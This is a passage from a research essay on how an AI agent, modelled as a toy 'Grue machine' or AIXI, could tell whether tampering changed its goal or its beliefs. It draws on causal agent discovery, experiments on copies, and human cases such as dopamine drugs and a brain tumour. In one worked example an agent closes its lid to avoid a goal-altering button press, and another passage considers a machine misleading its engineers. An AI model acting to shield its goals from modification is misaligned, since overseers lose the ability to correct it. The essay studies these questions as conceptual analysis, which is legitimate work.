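But the resulting graph is the same for a machine that wants many Grues and one that wants few, because both adapt when the apparatus changes. To tell them apart, one has to look at the direction in which the machine adapts and assume that it is trying to get what it ranks highest. Kenton and colleagues make that assumption openly, since their proof that the procedure finds the correct graph requires every agent to choose optimally after every intervention. This is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann call for.

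In a comment on the forum post *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objects that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and it can be observed only through its effects. This objection has less force for a Grue machine, whose wires and apparatus engineers can reach, than for something like a person's preferences. Leventov also points out that reflective agents can change their policy in response to a single event, while the method treats policies as fixed within each run. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, said in a discussion under zac_kenton's post that the main value of the work is conceptual clarification, and that practical algorithms are almost irrelevant to it.

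### An actor and a critic in one cabinet

Whether a change affects a goal or a belief can depend on how one divides the machine into parts. Kenton and colleagues show this with the actor-critic design, which is common in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. That action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward, and the critic adjusts its predictions to match the rewards.

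If an experimenter changes how actions affect the state, the critic's rule changes. If the experimenter makes the same change but holds the critic's rule fixed, the actor's rule stays the same, because the actor responds only to the critic's scores. The procedure therefore finds two agents, an actor that pursues high scores and a critic that pursues accurate ones. A model that doesn't treat the actor as an agent wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. A coarser model that merges the actor and critic correctly shows a single agent that pursues reward.

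Suppose the Grue machine has this design, with a reward of +1 for each Grue made and −1 for each Grue destroyed. The engineer reverses the scores, so that output 1 has a score of −1 and output 0 has a score of +1. The actor outputs 0 and gets a reward of −1. If the critic moves a score halfway to the observed reward each time, the score for 0 falls to 0, then −0.5, then −0.75, but never below −1. An actor that always chooses the output with the higher score will therefore destroy Grues forever. If it tries output 1 once, the reward of +1 raises the score for 1 from −1 to 0, and it makes Grues from then on.

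If the engineer reverses the reward instead, the machine also starts destroying Grues, but trying a 1 doesn't correct this behavior, because the critic learns that 1s bring a reward of −1. The actor pursues high scores in both cases, but for the machine as a whole, reversing the scores creates a false belief, while reversing the reward changes the goal.

### Tests on the Grue machine

The definition suggests a set of tests, though Kenton and colleagues don't apply it to tampering. The machine must be able to learn and must have the count, the camera and enough time. By their definition, a finished thermostat is not an agent, because it won't adapt if somebody turns the heater into a cooler. But the thermostat and its designers together might be one. For the same reason, the engineers must not intervene during the tests. If they repaired the Grue machine whenever the count fell, the machine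 and its engineers together would go back to making Grues after any kind of tampering.

Time matters because a false belief may be strong. Suppose the engineer has made the machine a million times more confident that 0s make Grues than that 1s do, and the apparatus is so noisy that each result favours the truth by only 9 to 1. After six results the odds still favour the false belief by about two to one, and after the seventh they favour the truth by nearly five to one. So losing the first six Grues would not be a sign that the machine's goal had changed.

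The most informative test is to cross the output wires after the tampering. A machine with a reversed goal will at first make Grues by accident, because its 0s arrive as 1s. Once it notices, it will output 1s and destroy Grues again. A machine that falsely believed that 0s make Grues will find that they now do, and will keep outputting 0s. If the engineer tampered with the machine by crossing its wires, crossing them again will undo the change.

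Another test gives the machine a way to reach the new outcome that takes time to set up. Suppose the room also contains a crusher, which the machine correctly understands. Opening it takes five steps of output 3, during which the machine can't make or destroy anything, and afterwards each 0 destroys ten Grues instead of one. With *n* steps left and plenty of Grues, the direct method destroys *n* Grues and the crusher destroys 10(*n* − 5). A machine trying to destroy Grues does better with the crusher if at least six steps remain, but not if only five do. If it opens the crusher in the first case and leaves it shut in the second, it is behaving as it would if its goal were to have few Grues, and we wouldn't expect a broken output to produce that pattern.

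Finally, the engineers can ask the machine to forecast the count after each possible output. If the machine might have a reason to mislead them, it is safer to read the forecasts from its world model. A machine that correctly forecasts 501 Grues after a 1 and 499 after a 0, and then freely chooses the 0, is not mistaken about the apparatus.

The table gives the results expected if the machine plans competently, occasionally tries other outputs and has had no chance to recover before each test begins. It includes the results for a machine whose output is stuck at 0.

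| Test | Reversed goal | False belief about the apparatus | Crossed output wires | Output stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it running with feedback | Keeps destroying Grues and finds faster ways | Switches to 1s and makes Grues | Switches to 0s and makes Grues | Destroys Grues at the same rate |
| Give it a correct manual for the apparatus | No improvement | Makes Grues at once | No improvement, since it already knew this | No improvement |
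| Cross the output wires (again) | Makes Grues briefly, then returns to destroying them | Makes Grues and carries on | Makes Grues and carries on | Makes Grues and carries on |
| Offer the crusher | Opens it when that destroys more Grues | Leaves it shut | Leaves it shut | Cannot open it |
| Check its forecasts | Correct for both outputs | Wrong until corrected | Wrong until it learns about the wires | Learns that its choices have no effect |

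Suppose, for illustration, that the four explanations start out equally likely, and that a machine with a reversed goal has a 90% chance of returning to destroying Grues after the wires are crossed, against 3% under each of the other explanations. If the machine does return to destroying them, the probability of a reversed goal rises from 25% to 0.9 ÷ 0.99, or about 91%. The crusher and the forecasts can raise it further because they check for different mistakes. Such tests identify what changed, but one would want randomised trials on copies to establish that the tampering caused the change.

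### What the tests miss

Some machines with an intact goal never compensate for crossed wires. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves that Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, ends up with the policy that would be best if nothing modified its actions. In the Grue room, such a machine would attribute each lost Grue to the 0 that reached the apparatus. It would correctly learn that 0s destroy Grues, but it would keep selecting 1s and losing Grues. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward do adapt. Langlois and Everitt also found that Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, may or may not adapt, depending on whether it learns from the actions it selected or from those carried out.

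The wire test can therefore fail in both directions. A Q-learner that wants Grues may look like a destroyer, and a Q-learner with a reversed goal may make Grues indefinitely once its wires are crossed. To guard against this, the engineers can read the selected action inside the cabinet, before it reaches the wires.

Goals that show only in rare situations are harder to catch. Suppose the tampering makes the machine destroy Grues only under conditions that occur at one step in a thousand. A test of 100 steps has about a 90% chance of missing them, and it would take about 3,000 steps to bring that chance down to 5%. Creating unusual conditions on purpose is quicker, but only if somebody thinks of the right ones. In theory, the procedure of Kenton and colleagues avoids this problem by trying every setting of the other variables. With ten ordinary variables and their ten mechanisms, each with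 two values, there are 380 ordered pairs to check and up to 262,144 settings of the rest for each pair, or about 100 million in all. More efficient procedures exist, but none can test a variable that the experimenter has left out. Kenton and colleagues show that such omissions can also change the result. If the model omits what an agent wants, the procedure labels the immediate causes of that thing as the agent's utilities, so an engineer who forgot to include the Grues might conclude that the machine cares about the movements of the apparatus.

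Tampering can also change a component that serves both goals and abilities. Suppose the program uses the cell that holds +1 both to forecast whether an output will raise or lower the count and to rank the forecasts. When a press changes the cell to −1, the machine expects 1s to destroy Grues and also wants to destroy them, so it keeps outputting 1s and its behavior looks unchanged. When its forecasts fail, it relearns what both outputs do and starts outputting 0s. An engineer who watched only the first few steps would conclude that the press was harmless, and one who arrived later might blame the learning for the switch to 0s. If the program can't relearn, the two errors keep canceling, and the machine goes on making Grues while trying to destroy them.

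## Experiments on copies, and the step from the copy to oneself

The Grue agent could learn what pressing the button does to a Grue machine by watching other machines, without anyone pressing its own button. It receives the other machines' outputs as percepts, so even an agent like AIXI can treat them as evidence. The agent has to believe that it runs on the same kind of machine before it can apply the result to itself, and it also has to know which machine it runs on to protect that machine.

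### Finding one's own machine

Animals solve a simpler version of this problem when they distinguish sensations they cause from sensations the world causes. The biologist Erich von Holst called the first kind reafference and the second exafference. Shaking a branch and resting a hand on a branch that the wind is shaking produce similar signals in the skin and joints, but only the signals from shaking the branch oneself are reafference.

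Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, describe an early experiment with a fly inside a striped cylinder. When the cylinder rotated, the fly turned to compensate for the apparent motion. It did not do this when it moved by itself in a still cylinder, although the stripes crossed its eyes in essentially the same way. After the experimenters rotated its head by 180 degrees, so that its eyes swapped sides, the fly overcorrected for its own movements and began to spin. The usual explanation is that the nervous system predicts the effects of each movement from a copy of the motor command, and attributes any difference between the prediction and what the animal senses to the outside world.

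An agent that only ever receives the mixture has to learn that prediction somehow. Wilkins and Stathis propose that it compare acting with doing nothing:

$$\delta(a)=E[X'(a)]-E[X'(\varnothing)]$$

Here *X′* is the next observation, *a* is an action and ∅ is doing nothing. Suppose the Grue agent is back in the hall with eight identical cabinets and can also output nothing for a step. It sends pulses at random moments. If the light on cabinet 3 flashes on 90% of steps with a pulse and 10% of steps without one, the agent's effect on that light is 0.8. If the light on cabinet 5 flashes on 60% of steps either way, the agent has no effect on it. The timing must be random because an agent that sent pulses only when the hall was busy would see every light flash more often after a pulse.

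Without the comparison, an agent can attribute to itself effects it did not cause. Wilkins and Stathis discuss a walking robot that learned to predict its sensations on flat ground. It counted the pull of gravity among its own effects, and they expect it would fail to keep its balance on Mars. Their own method assumes that an action's effect stays the same over time. That assumption fails if the body ages or somebody tampers with it, so the agent would have to repeat the check.

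Kwon and Choe write in *Internal State Predictability as an Evolutionary Precursor of Self-Awareness and Agency* that the humanoid robot Nico identified itself in a similar way, from the relationship between its motor activity and the motion it saw. They suggest that an agent's own actions stand out because it can predict them. They evolved about 130 simulated controllers that balanced a pole and measured how well a small neural network could predict each controller's internal activity. The ten most predictable controllers (average success rate 96%) did better from harder starting positions than the ten least predictable (32%). This links predictability to performance but doesn't test self-recognition. Predictability also wouldn't help in the hall, where the agent could predict an identical machine as easily as itself.

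A mirror would show the agent the cabinet behind its own camera, but the agent would still be looking for whatever moves when it acts. Like the ten random digits, these checks let the agent find only the machine that carries out its commands, which could be a relay.

An agent can get a different kind of evidence by interfering with a machine it suspects is its own brain. In Dennett's (1978) story *Where Am I?*, the narrator's brain has been moved to a vat in Houston and connected to his body by radio. He stands in front of the vat and asks whether the brain is his. The project director tells him to switch off its transmitter, and when he does, he slumps into the technicians' arms. This shows only that his commands to his body pass through the vat, which would also be true if the vat held just a relay.

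Later he tries the switch again and nothing happens. The scientists have built a computer duplicate of his brain, kept it running on the same inputs, and put it in control of his body. The switch makes him faint again only when he hands control back to the brain. If an agent switched off a cabinet and noticed nothing, the cabinet might therefore be a backup, or the agent might be running on one. It would have to test combinations of machines to find out.

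The agent could also change what happens inside a machine while leaving it on. Suppose AIXI runs on a laptop and finds that laptop in the room. If it flips a bit in the laptop's memory and suddenly sees blue, it might reasonably conclude that the laptop is itself. Bensinger, writing as Rob B, denies that AIXI could conclude this. He writes that "AIXI can entertain every physical hypothesis, but not every indexical hypothesis". An indexical hypothesis is one about which thing in the world is "me".

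One of Bensinger's commenters, dankane, made the proposal more precise. In this version, AIXI notices a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own. It makes a trivial change to BRAIN so that their outputs should differ at some unimportant moment, and sees that BRAIN's output, not its own, affects the world. Bensinger calls the scenario reasonable but says AIXI would treat BRAIN as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot. It could learn to repair or improve BRAIN, but it wouldn't expect any change to BRAIN to stop its own thinking. The commenter replied that AIXI would at least expect to lose its influence on the world if it destroyed BRAIN, which is reason enough to be careful.

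The commenter seems right about hammers, but what AIXI can learn from the button depends on which bits it flips. Flipping a bit in the camera's buffer changes what AIXI sees, and flipping one in the output register changes what the apparatus does. AIXI can learn about both because the results reach it as percepts that its chosen action doesn't explain. Changing the memory cell that holds +1 affects which output AIXI chooses, but AIXI takes its choices as given, so it could map the laptop's inputs and outputs in detail and still miss the part that fixes its goal.

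Design documents could supply that part of the map, provided the agent can connect them to itself. In a shorter version of his dialogue, Rob B points out that AIXI can't consider whether the "4" it senses is the same thing as a certain string of bits in one of its candidate worlds. An agent with revisable bridge hypotheses could read that the cell at a certain address ranks plans, find from its random pulses that it controls cabinet 3, and give some probability to the claim that the cell at that address in cabinet 3 ranks its own plans.

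### What a twin's accident can teach

People rarely test dangerous changes on themselves first. Bensinger gives the example of a hallucinogen he has never tried. He can study its effects on other people, on mice or on computers that simulate brains. He knows how his own brain states correspond to his experiences, so he can infer what those other minds are experiencing, and from that what he would experience himself. Both inferences rely on his belief that he is like them. He argues that AIXI has no such belief, so even if two AIXI-type agents were physically identical, neither could draw direct conclusions about itself from the other.

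An agent may not need a correct theory of the mind for this kind of learning. Another commenter on Bensinger's dialogue observed that religious people who expect to survive death still wear helmets where heavy things might fall on them.

The commenter matheist suggested that two identical AIXI-type machines with cameras and mirrors might come to recognise each other to some extent. Another commenter, cromulented, replied that this wouldn't teach them about death, because machine A would still receive input after machine B was destroyed, and B's destruction would be just another percept to A. If the twins were AIXItl machines, neither one's hypothesis class would contain a full model of the other, either.

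In response, matheist strengthened the proposal. Several AIXItl machines now share a room, and each has a socket for reading the others' observations and rewards. After some years, one machine might find that the simplest programs that account for everything it has seen "compute me in the same way that they compute those things over there". Somebody then drops an anvil on one machine. The others plug into it, read garbage, and conclude that they should avoid anvils.

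The size of the model matters less in this version, since A doesn't need a full model of B to learn what anvils do to cables. B's destruction is a percept for A, like all of A's other evidence. The outcome depends on whether the hypothesis that best predicts B's garbage also predicts garbage for A. A commenter, Cyan, argued that it should, because a program that makes an exception for AIXI's own machine must describe that exception, which makes the program longer. Someone else objected that every program AIXI uses already has to single out AIXI's machine to read its inputs there.

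That is true, but a program can read its inputs at a certain place without exempting that place from physics. Suppose the programs that fit the history all contain the rule "a crushed cable carries garbage", and that adding "except the cable I read from" takes 10 bits. The program without the exception then has 1,024 times the weight of the program with it, so A should expect garbage if an anvil falls on its own cable. On this point matheist's proposal looks sound, although A would expect the garbage to keep arriving forever and wouldn't expect its thinking to stop.

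If somebody presses B's button, A sees B start to destroy Grues, and the programs that predict best will contain the rule "a press reverses what a machine outputs". But AIXI's formula feeds A's own outputs into every program from outside, so exempting them from the rule adds no bits to a program. A can therefore become certain of what a press does to every other machine in the building and still forecast 600 Grues after a press of its own button.

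### One agent on many machines

An agent that runs on several synchronised machines avoids part of this problem. The commenter itaibn0 suggested that such an agent could learn about its own death by losing its machines one at a time. Another commenter, lmm, asked why it would care. The agent would discover that destroying a certain building in New York makes its view of the city go black and stops its effectors there, but it might see the building only as a useful ally. The reply was that if losing machines doesn't set back the agent's goals, even an agent with a correct view of itself has no reason to mind. The agent's machines differ from an ally in that it has fine control over them, and their actions follow its output signal.

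The same arrangement helps with the button, although the commenters didn't discuss changes of goal. Suppose the Grue agent runs on five cabinets at five sites, each makes one Grue per step, and somebody presses the button at one site. The cabinet there starts to output 0, so the total rises by three per step instead of five. The copies on the other four cabinets still want Grues, and they see that the fifth cabinet's output differs from the one they chose. Even AIXI can use this evidence. If faults cause a wrong output at only 1% of steps, four wrong outputs in a row shift the odds that the button has an effect from a million to one against to about a hundred to one in favour.

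After two or three such losses, the simplest rule covers all five sites, and the agent forecasts a loss of five Grues per step if somebody presses all five buttons. A single cabinet couldn't learn this, because after a press it had no unaltered part left to notice the change. The agent's forecast is right, but it still treats the press as something that overrides its commands, so it doesn't believe the press would change what it pursues. The argument works only if each cabinet computes its choice separately. In the original proposal, the machines shared all their data and formed a single agent, and itaibn0 set aside cases in which they split apart.

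### An experiment on copies

Most agents run on one machine, so they have to learn from copies, which are other machines with the same design and, before any tampering, the same goal function. Software is easy to copy, so an agent could study many more copies than a doctor could study patients with the same injury. The following experiment and its numbers are made up for illustration.

The engineers set up 100 copies of the Grue machine, each in its own room, and assign them at random to five groups of 20. Without random assignment, the engineers might open the cabinets of machines that were already acting strangely, then blame the tampering for faults that came before it. In one group they change the goal cell from +1 to −1. In a second they alter the table that predicts what each output does, in a third they cross the output wires, and in a fourth they change the fan controller.

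The last group gets a sham operation. The engineers open the cabinet for the same length of time, leave the machine running as they do in every group, and write +1 over the +1 that is already there. If opening the cabinet alone disturbed the machine, the disturbance would appear in the sham group.

Observers then score what each copy pursues, without knowing which group it is in, using tests such as crossing its wires and offering it the crusher. If they counted only lost Grues, three of the five groups would look alike.

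| Part altered | Copies | Changed goal | False forecasts | Faulty output or breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal cell | 20 | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Table of predicted effects | 20 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Output wires | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Fan controller | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| None (sham operation) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If changing the goal cell had no effect, and the same 18 copies would have changed their goals anyway, the chance that all 18 would be in that group rather than the sham group would be about one in 600 million. In the other groups, alterations elsewhere cause different faults, so the effect is specific to this cell.

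The engineers then try to reverse the change by restoring the +1 in nine of the 18 changed copies, picked at random. The other nine get a sham repair that writes −1 over −1. If all nine restored copies go back to making Grues and none of the others do, the cell was maintaining the new goal and the operation hadn't just damaged the machine. If nine copies recovered by luck alone, they would be exactly the nine restored ones only once in 48,620 times. Since the machines keep running throughout, the result would also show that the program reads the cell after start-up. Otherwise, neither the tampering nor the repair would have had any effect.

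To forecast the effect on one more copy, the agent can use Laplace's rule, which starts from the assumption that every rate of change between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *k* changes in *n* trials, it gives

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}=\frac{18+1}{20+2}=\frac{19}{22}\approx 0.86$$

With only 20 copies, the true rate is still uncertain. On the same assumption, there is a 95% chance that it lies between about 0.70 and 0.97.

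### The similarity premise

The 0.86 applies to the next copy off the shelf. Before the agent can apply it to itself, it needs the similarity premise, which is the belief that its own choices are produced in the same way as a copy's. If *s* is its credence in the premise, *q* the rate among copies, and *b* the chance that the tampering would change its goal even if the premise were false, its credence that the tampering would change its own goal is

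$$P(\text{my goal changes})=s\,q+(1-s)\,b$$

Suppose *b* is 0.01, and two agents have seen the same experiment and agree about every copy. The agent with a credence of 0.9 in the premise gets 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.78. The agent with a credence of 0.01 gets 0.01 × 0.86 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02.

Suppose both agents use these figures to predict their own later outputs. If somebody presses the button with 100 steps to go, the agent that believes the premise forecasts about 444 Grues, and the agent that doubts it forecasts about 596. Suppose also that the chance of a press is 10% and that closing the lid reduces output by one Grue. The believer closes the lid because it expects to lose about 16 Grues by leaving it open, while the doubter expects to lose about 0.4 and so leaves it open.

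Testing more copies won't change the doubter's mind. If 1,800 out of 2,000 copies had changed their goals, its credence would still be about 0.02, because the extra trials improve *q* but don't affect *s*. With the original 20 copies, increasing *s* from 0.01 to 0.5 would raise the doubter's credence to 0.44.

However, experiments on machines of other designs can raise *b*. If tampering with a suitable part changes the goal in ten different designs, an agent that doubts it is a copy of any of them still has some reason to expect that such tampering would change its own goal. Bensinger's inferences from mice are of this kind. These inferences still assume that the agent is some kind of machine, and a Cartesian agent doesn't assume that about itself.

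### Shared records

Build records are the most direct support for the premise. They might show that the agent and the copies run the same program on the same boards, and that the same routine reads the goal cell in each. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that agents can come to behave alike because the same process created them, as when several AIs are made from one base model. It measures their similarity by how well their programs compress together. For example, if describing one Grue machine takes 1,000 bits, describing two separately takes 2,000, but describing one and noting that the other is identical might take 1,010. A universe in which the agent matches the copy then starts with 2⁹⁹⁰ times the weight of any particular universe with two unrelated programs of that length.

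AIXI doesn't get this saving, because its hypotheses don't have to describe what produces its own choices. An agent that models its actions and percepts jointly does get it, so it has some credence in the premise from the start.

The same paper gives a second source of similarity: agents with similar tasks may arrive at similar strategies independently. Such similarity helps predict what another agent will do in ordinary circumstances, but it supports the similarity premise much less strongly. Two machines might make Grues equally well even though one keeps its goal in a memory cell and the other has it wired into every board. Changing the cell would reverse the first machine's goal and do nothing to the second's. Records can also be out of date or describe a different cabinet from the one the agent runs on.

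### Matching choices

The agent can check the records by comparing its choices with a copy's on the same inputs. Suppose a copy would match the agent on 99% of two-way choices if the premise is true and on half of them if it is false. Each match favours the premise by 1.98 to 1. Ten matches in a row favour it by about 926 to 1, enough to raise the agent's credence in it from 0.01 to 0.90.

The choices have to be ones on which other Grue-lovers would differ. Any competent machine that wants Grues outputs 1 when a 1 makes a Grue, so agreement on that is weak evidence. Shared mistakes and shared preferences between equally good plans are better evidence.

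An agent needs to interpret the matches correctly. If a second cabinet always shows the digit AIXI chose, the simplest program that predicts this probably sends AIXI's action to both cabinets. AIXI would then regard the copy as an extra limb. If somebody tampered with the copy, AIXI would learn that the limb had stopped responding to its actions, but it would learn nothing about itself.

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* can treat the match as a sign that they share a program. The paper illustrates this with two identical copies playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent that knows it is playing its twin takes its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the twin will cooperate too. The Grue agent needs to reason in the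 opposite direction, from what tampering did to the twin to what tampering would do to the agent itself.

Matching choices can't fully establish the premise, however many there are. In Dennett's story, the scientists ran the brain and its duplicate side by side for weeks and got identical outputs. The narrator says this encouraged them but didn't prove that they had copied the brain's functional structure. The evidence is weakest for the part that matters here, because a machine that uses the goal cell and a machine with the same goal in its wiring produce the same outputs as long as nobody changes the cell.

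### A small change to the agent itself

To test the mechanism, somebody has to change the agent. In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia suggests putting a magnet on one of AIXI's fuses so that AIXI can see its right arm slow down. That change affects the arm, but the Grue agent needs a change that affects its choices without endangering its goal.

Suppose the room has two identical apparatuses, left and right, and the agent picks one at each step. The choice doesn't affect the number of Grues. According to the records, a tie-breaking cell determines the choice, and in earlier trials the copies chose the side it indicated 95% of the time. On twelve occasions, the engineers toss a coin and set the agent's own cell to left or right. They don't tell the agent, because it might then go along with the setting on purpose. Another machine records each setting and each choice, and the agent receives the log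 at the end.

If all twelve choices match the settings, each match favours the premise by 0.95 to 0.5, or 1.9 to 1. Together, the twelve matches favour it by about 2,200 to 1, which raises a credence of 0.01 to about 0.96. Somebody else has to keep the log because the tampering might also affect the agent's memory, and an agent can easily find reasons afterwards for whatever it chose. The result applies most directly to tie-breaking. To extend it to the goal cell, the agent needs evidence from the records that the same routine reads both cells.

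AIXI would draw the wrong conclusion from this test too. It receives the log after making its choices, so a program gains weight by predicting each entry from the preceding choice. AIXI would notice that the entries match its choices, but it would conclude that choosing left causes the log entry to be "left", not that the setting caused the choice.

Even if the agent has good evidence that a copy works as it does, this can stop being true. Dennett's narrator has a switch that transfers control of his body between his brain and its duplicate, and for a long time flipping it makes no difference. Then he flips it during a lecture, and the other mind takes over, relieved. The two had begun to diverge two weeks earlier, and since then it had been unable to control the body or tell anybody. The narrator hadn't noticed because he tested the switch only every few months. Copies of the Grue machine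 that learn from different rooms will also diverge. Their goal cells may still work alike after their beliefs about the apparatus differ, so the agent would need to keep checking the specific parts that the experiment concerned.

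## Human patients and language models whose internals were changed

The 100 copies were imaginary, but comparable changes have happened to real brains and AI systems. Doctors prescribe drugs that act on the brain's reward system, tumours press on the parts of the brain that restrain behaviour, and researchers change numbers inside language models while they run. In each case, we can ask whether the change altered what the person or model pursued, and whether the person or model could tell.

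Being able to tell can mean noticing a change, naming it, or knowing that one's goal has changed. After its button was pressed, the Grue agent would notice the change if it registered that something was out of order. It would name the change if it could say what was different, for instance that it had begun to destroy Grues. To know that its goal had changed, it would have to believe that it now ranked outcomes differently. People often do one of these without another. A man on a new medicine may feel odd without being able to say how, and a man who accurately reports that he gambles every night may attribute it to having retired.

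### Dopamine drugs and compulsive gambling

People with Parkinson's disease lose brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement and learn from rewards. Many take a dopamine agonist, a drug that acts directly on the brain's dopamine receptors. Some patients on these drugs began to gamble, shop or seek sex compulsively. Most of the early evidence came from case reports and small samples, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*.

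*Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Weintraub, Koester and Potenza, 2010) reported a much larger study, DOMINION, of 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. The researchers used a sampling procedure fixed in advance to pick patients at random during clinic visits, and interviewed them about gambling, sexual behaviour, buying and binge eating. The raters didn't know which patients took which drugs. At least one of the four disorders affected 13.6% of the patients, including 17.1% of those on a dopamine agonist and 6.9% of the rest. Early figures reported by the medical news site MDedge put compulsive buying at 7.2% among patients on an agonist and 2.9% among the rest, compulsive sexual behaviour at 4.4% and 1.7%, and pathological gambling at 3.5% and 1.6%.

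If the drugs cause the whole difference, they account for about 60% of the cases among patients on an agonist (10.2 of the 17.1 percentage points). But DOMINION recorded each patient only once, and nobody assigned the drugs at random. Younger patients are more prone to these disorders, so if doctors also gave agonists more often to younger patients, part of the difference would come from age.

Other findings are strong evidence that the drugs are a cause. In two studies, patients who had not yet taken any Parkinson's medication had no more of these symptoms than healthy people. Researchers also followed patients on agonists who had no such disorder at the start, and 39% developed one within four years. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, a study in Spain, found that the risk rose with the agonist dose, although DOMINION had found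 no such pattern.

The behaviours also often stop when doctors reduce the dose or withdraw the drug. The evidence for this comes mostly from case reports, but a European survey supports it. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study* found that most of the behaviours were more common among people taking agonists than among people who had stopped. Patients who develop these behaviours are probably the most likely to stop taking the drug, so if the behaviours outlasted the treatment, we would expect former users to have the higher rate.

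Newer estimates of how many patients develop these disorders vary widely. The Spanish study found them in 12.7% of 613 patients, compared with 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's. MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s patients may be higher than thought* reported a French-led study of 411 patients in which about 45% had such a disorder at some point over five years. In Brazil, *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* (2026) found symptoms in 42 of 90 patients. *Redefining Non-Motor Symptoms in Parkinson’s Disease*, a 2025 review, gives a range of 6% to 45%. Much of the variation is probably because the studies count different things. DOMINION counted current disorders, the five-year study also counted disorders that had come and gone, and the Brazilian researchers used a screening questionnaire, which picks up milder symptoms.

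These patients' goals change in the everyday sense that they pursue things they didn't pursue before. It is less clear whether the drug changes how they rank outcomes, because it also affects how they learn. According to the 2025 review, agonists bias learning from rewards. In one brain-imaging experiment, patients with these disorders learned faster from gains when they took an agonist.

A simple model shows how this could make somebody gamble without changing what he wants. Suppose a gambler keeps an estimate *V* of what a bet is worth and corrects it after each result *r*:

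$$V \leftarrow V+\alpha\,(r-V)$$

The slot machine pays him 1 with probability 0.4 and costs him 1 with probability 0.6, so on average he loses 0.2 per bet. If *α* is the same after good and bad results, his estimate hovers around −0.2 and he has reason to stop. Now suppose the drug sets *α* to 0.3 after results better than he expected, and leaves it at 0.1 after worse ones. The upward and downward corrections then balance when

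$$0.4\times0.3\,(1-V)=0.6\times0.1\,(V+1)$$

which gives *V* = 1/3. He now expects to win a third of his stake each time, and he keeps playing because he wants money as much as he ever did.

This explanation is incomplete, since patients with these disorders also show a stronger preference for immediate rewards over later ones, which looks more like a change in how they rank outcomes. Some patients stopped taking agonists after brain surgery for Parkinson's. Their compulsive behaviour improved but they became more apathetic, which suggests the drugs affect how strongly people pursue rewards in general. Telling a gambler the true odds would help separate the two explanations, as giving a Grue machine a correct manual would, but the DOMINION interviews only established what patients did.

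### A tumour that grew back

In 2003, the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow published the case of a 40-year-old schoolteacher whose change in behaviour reversed twice. According to CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*, he began collecting pornography in 2000, much of it involving children and adolescents, and later made advances to his young stepdaughter. A court convicted him, and he failed a rehabilitation programme because he couldn't stop asking for sex. The day before his sentencing, he went to hospital with a headache.

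A scan showed that an egg-sized tumour had displaced his right orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps to restrain impulses. After surgeons removed the tumour, his behaviour improved, he completed a treatment programme, and he eventually went home. *From Neuroscience to Law* recounts that about a year later he again had a persistent headache and began secretly collecting pornography. A new scan showed that the tumour had regrown. After a second operation, the urges subsided again.

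A man with a tumour might start to behave badly for unrelated reasons, since many people change in middle age and some of them have tumours. It is much harder to put down to chance that the man's behaviour improved after the operation, worsened when the tumour regrew, and improved again after the second operation. Suppose, for illustration, that these changes were unrelated to the tumour, and that each had one chance in twenty of coinciding with a change in it. The probability of all three matches would be 1/8,000. The reversals also suggest that the tumour was maintaining the behaviour, as restoring the +1 did for the goal cell in the Grue machines.

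The calculation somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence. Neurologists are more likely to publish striking cases than dull ones, and nobody gave this patient a sham operation for comparison. Arrest and the threat of prison might have frightened him into behaving better after the first operation. But fear of prison doesn't explain why he relapsed when the tumour returned, or why he recovered once it was gone.

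It is unclear whether the tumour gave the man a new aim. Burns told CBS News that it might have released urges he already had. *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia* (Joyal, 2023) reviewed 64 cases, including this one, in which sexual behaviour towards children followed brain damage or disease. Most of the patients also did other impulsive things, such as stealing or overeating. Joyal therefore concludes that these cases mostly reflect a general loss of restraint or heightened sexual drive, and rarely a new sexual interest.

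But earlier interests don't explain most of the cases. Of the 26 patients whose earlier sexual interests were recorded, only five had shown an interest in children. The schoolteacher also doesn't perfectly fit the pattern of pure impulsiveness. Patients with acquired conditions like his typically plan little and don't try to hide what they do. Atlas of Science's *Pedophilia emerging in a 64 years old pediatrician*, for example, describes a doctor who left his office door open. The schoolteacher collected in secret after the regrowth, which took at least some foresight, as opening the crusher would for a Grue machine.

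The neurologist Mario Mendez described four people who broke the law while they had frontotemporal dementia, a disease that damages the front and sides of the brain. They understood what they were doing and what might follow, but weren't concerned enough to be deterred, so false beliefs about the consequences are unlikely to explain their behavior. Similarly, a Grue machine that forecasts correctly and still destroys Grues has accurate beliefs but makes different choices than before. In people, though, it is still hard to tell whether someone cares less about an outcome or is less able to act on that concern.

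### What the patients could tell

The schoolteacher knew that what he was doing was wrong, but Swerdlow told CBS News that "he thought there wasn't anything wrong with him". According to the case report, he didn't remember having abnormal urges for most of his life. So he could apparently have inferred from his memories that he had changed, yet he didn't treat the change as a sign of illness. He was relieved to have the tumour as an explanation, according to a press report that LEAD Action News reprinted. The scan and his doctors' knowledge of other people's brains let him connect his urges to the tumour, which his own experience had not.

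Brain damage can impair the ability a person would use to notice it. Neurologists call impaired awareness of one's own deficits anosognosia. *Executive anosognosia in progressive supranuclear palsy versus Parkinson's disease* (2026) links it to problems in frontal areas, including the orbitofrontal cortex, which the schoolteacher's tumour had displaced. Similarly, the Grue agent that recomputes its past choices with a reversed goal cell will judge its new behaviour correct.

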